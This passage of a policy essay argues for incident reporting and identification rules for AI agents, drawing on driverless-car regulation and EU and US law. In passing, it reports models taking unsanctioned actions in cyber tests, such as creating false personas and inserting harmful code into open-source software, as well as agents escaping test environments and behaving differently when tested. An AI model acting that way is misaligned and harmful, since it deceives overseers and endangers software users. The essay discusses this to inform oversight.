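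Companies have good reason to let agents make their early mistakes in closed settings, where the damage can be limited, much as Kodiak first ran its trucks without drivers in an oilfield. Keeping a model inside the company can also protect the public from misuse. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because the model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and the company promised to wait for safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

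But what one company learns about its agents' mistakes may stay inside that company. Suppose agents make a certain serious mistake once in every million tasks, and 200 companies each give them 50,000 tasks a month. Each company sees the mistake about once in 20 months and probably treats it as a fluke. Together the companies see it ten times a month, which would be enough to find the cause if they pooled their reports, but no company has much reason to publish its failures first. If the public used the agents, the same mistakes would turn up in complaints, news stories and researchers' tests.

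Outside testers find problems when they have access. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests. Among other things, the models tried to set up false personas online and to slip harmful code into open-source software.

A company that uses agents on its own ledgers can learn more safely in a closed setting, since most of its mistakes harm only the company. This argument is much weaker for AI developers, whose agents have already broken into another company's systems, and for insurers and employers whose internal agents make decisions about outsiders. In those cases, a duty to report near misses, like the one in Western Australia's mines, would add little burden and keep most of the advantages of a closed setting. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymised report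 on the incidents that developers disclose under SB 53. If the report is almost empty for a year with several known escapes from test environments, the definition of an incident is too narrow.

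## Oversight of agents that act in public

An insurer holds all the evidence when its internal agent makes a mistake, but when agents deal with strangers, each side holds only part of it, and the harm can reach far more people. Suppose a traveller's agent books a room through a hotel's agent, and she later finds that she can't cancel. Her log contains a request for a flexible booking, and the hotel's log contains an acceptance of its standard terms. Anyone with both logs could find the mistake in minutes, but neither side has to show its log to the other.

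Outsiders can at least see some of the failures. An ambulance crew knows when a robotaxi is in its way and can complain. In July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Mistakes by software agents are harder to see. A woman whose agent orders the wrong printer knows about her own order, but only the developer can tell whether the agent made the same mistake for ten thousand other people.

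### Permits, crash reports and ride data

California licenses driverless cars in stages. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can deploy. Light vehicles need 50,000 test miles to move to the next stage, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies also have to satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules don't change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

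For a shopping agent, the closest equivalent to a safety driver is an approval step. A regulator could first require approval for every payment, then drop the requirement for small refundable purchases, and later for larger ones. If 50,000 test purchases produced no serious errors, and the tests resembled real use, the true error rate would probably be below 1 in 16,700. At 2.5 million purchases a day, that would still allow up to about 150 serious errors daily.

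California's permits also cover known roads, whereas a shopping agent may visit any website, and websites change without notice. Permits work only if there is a company to license. Waymo runs all its cars and Meta runs every copy of Muse, but anyone can install OpenClaw at home. A permit scheme would therefore apply to the companies with the most careful designs but not to the hobbyists who give agents the most freedom.

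The DMV's power to intervene later would transfer better to agents. It can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather when public safety requires it, according to CDLLife, a trucking news site. A regulator could limit how many users an agent has, or how much it spends, after an incident. Driverless car companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. Banks and shops could use a similar hotline to report a misbehaving agent, if they could tell whose it was.

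NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a federal order from 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and the rest monthly. A company has to report even if it disputes the account or hasn't verified it, so it can't leave out crashes it considers someone else's fault.

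That crash-reporting rule would suit agents well, but a regulator would first have to define what counts as a crash. A collision leaves visible damage, but when an agent pays a thief, the record looks much like that of any other purchase. The regulator could instead use payments that customers dispute. Developers would report disputes over orders their agents placed, regardless of who was at fault. Payment companies could check the totals where agents pay with their own tokens, as in Mastercard's scheme. Disputes would still miss leaked private data and bad purchases that customers never noticed.

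Agents that people run at home would be the hardest to cover. NHTSA has a similar problem with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order for no longer requiring reports of some crashes in which such a car had to be towed.

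NHTSA also doesn't collect mileage, so its counts can't show which company's cars crash more often per mile. California's robotaxi data includes mileage, and by the figures in Hubbard's article, Waymo's collisions per mile fell by about two fifths in one quarter. Reports about agents would likewise need to include how much work the agents did. A company with 3,000 disputes on 3 million purchases would have a dispute rate of 0.1%, while a rival with 500 disputes on 50,000 purchases would have a rate of 1%, despite having one sixth as many disputes. Purchases are easy to count, but other work has no agreed unit, since answering an email could count as one task or five.

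### Why an unknown agent is hard to trust

Oversight of large companies doesn't help an agent decide whether to deal with another agent it has never met. In an August 2026 paper for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to establish whether such an agent is trustworthy. Good behaviour becomes evidence only over repeated dealings, and a dishonest agent can behave well to build a good record. Suppose a seller's agent completes 20 honest sales of $10 each, then takes $2,000 for goods that never arrive. Its record was perfect until the last sale, and building that record cost the seller almost nothing.

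Testing has a similar limit. A test can reveal that an agent is able to do something harmful, but an agent that passes every test may still behave differently once the stakes are real. Agents are also poor at spotting deception. In a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which players look for hidden enemies, the deceiving agents won 70% of games, though the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

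Reputation scores don't solve the problem either, because one operator can register hundreds of agents that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

People buy from strangers all the time without establishing that they are honest, because a refund or a small price limits the loss. Several of the controls that Reid and colleagues propose work the same way, and a deployer can apply them alone:

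- Give the agent a narrow job and few tools, so that no outsider can make it do serious damage.
- Decide in advance which outside agents it may deal with, how much it may risk and when it must withdraw.
- Treat whatever an outside tool returns as data, and remove anything that looks like an instruction.
- Set hard limits on how fast the agent acts and how much it spends.
- Have testers play the part of a hostile agent.

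With a $100 limit on new sellers, the $2,000 fraud costs $100.

Other controls require cooperation, including signatures on shared tools, registers that link each agent to a responsible person, and pooled incident reports. Reid and colleagues compare the missing register with Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. No widely trusted body issues similar credentials to agents, and withdrawing them would be awkward. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks but not an agent that runs for months. The paper presents a selection of controls but does not test how well they work, and it does not cover interactions between two personal agents.

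Reliable identification is only part of overseeing an agent. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a conceptual study, points out that records of where something came from don't determine whether an agent's action was acceptable under the other party's policy. For example, a real customer's verified agent can still order 400 chairs instead of 40.

### Rules and regulators in late 2026

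The European Union has the clearest rule on identification. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. If a developer can't predict whom its agent will meet, it must build the agent to disclose this wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

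The rule protects people but does little for shops that want to recognise agents. The guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems when the output isn't meant to reach a person. An agent that emails a hotel receptionist has to identify itself, but one that only clicks through a shop's pages probably doesn't. The rule would probably not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, even in Europe. The rule also doesn't apply when an employee properly reviews an AI draft before sending it.

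The United States has no federal equivalent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is exploring how agents could prove their identity and permissions, but Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* notes that its frameworks aren't binding. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including those carried out through agents, though usually after customers have lost money. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

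The EU's incident rules focus on other risks. Developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). It has also issued a reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). Ordinary shopping isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A flaw that cost a million shoppers $20 each might not have to be reported under either scheme.

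An amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act's timetable. The dates below come from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and from the Commission's guidelines.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by AI systems that deal directly with people |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August; ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
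| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned |

Stand-alone high-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). (Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for some time. Developers update agents constantly, so they and regulators will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

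Supervision depends on whether the same company built the agent and the model it runs on. If so, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of the system and receives its serious incident reports, as with ChatGPT's agent mode. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists exceptions, including financial institutions, where national authorities stay in charge. A start-up that builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's model would also answer to a national authority, so two shopping agents that run on the same model can have different supervisors.

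### Waiting, or writing rules now

If agents spread through closed workplaces first, governments could use the delay to learn before they write rules for public agents. The EU's experience supports this. It set a date for its high-risk rules, then postponed them partly because companies didn't yet have the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The US government was still developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road in July 2026, nearly six years after Waymo opened to the public (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)), so its rules can address mishaps that have already happened. Agents still make well under 1% of online purchases, and many ask before they pay, so waiting does little harm at present.

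But the delay may be too short. The odds given earlier imply an 80% chance that closed settings lead by at most three years or don't lead at all. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its disclosure rule took effect more than five years later. At that pace, a law proposed today would take effect in early 2032, while personal errands could reach wide use between mid-2027 and 2028. Even the postponement, which legislators treated as urgent, took eight months to go from proposal to law. Companies also learn little about thieves from using agents that read only the company's own ledgers.

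The case for acting now is that governments may be unable to add some forms of oversight later. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure, such as identity registers, is cheaper to build while agents are still scarce, and may become impossible to add once they operate at scale. Incidents that go unrecorded in 2027 will be even harder to reconstruct in 2030. NHTSA began requiring crash reports the year after Waymo's public launch, so the government has five years of reports to draw on as it writes rules on the vehicles' behaviour.

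Early rules can also do harm by locking in a poor identification standard, or by burdening small developers while missing agents that people run at home. Both objections are serious for permits, which would be hard to design well today, but weaker for reporting. If the 20 largest providers of personal agents each spent $1 million a year on reports, the total would be $20 million, the same as the loss from one flaw that takes $20 from each of a million people. The reports would pay for themselves if they prevented one such flaw a year.

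Governments should therefore require identification and incident reports now, starting with agents that have more than a million users, and wait to introduce permits and detailed rules on behaviour until the reports show what goes wrong. This will mean a few years of extra paperwork if the public takes up agents slowly, but regulators will already have a year of figures to compare if one in five adults has an agent running errands by 2028.
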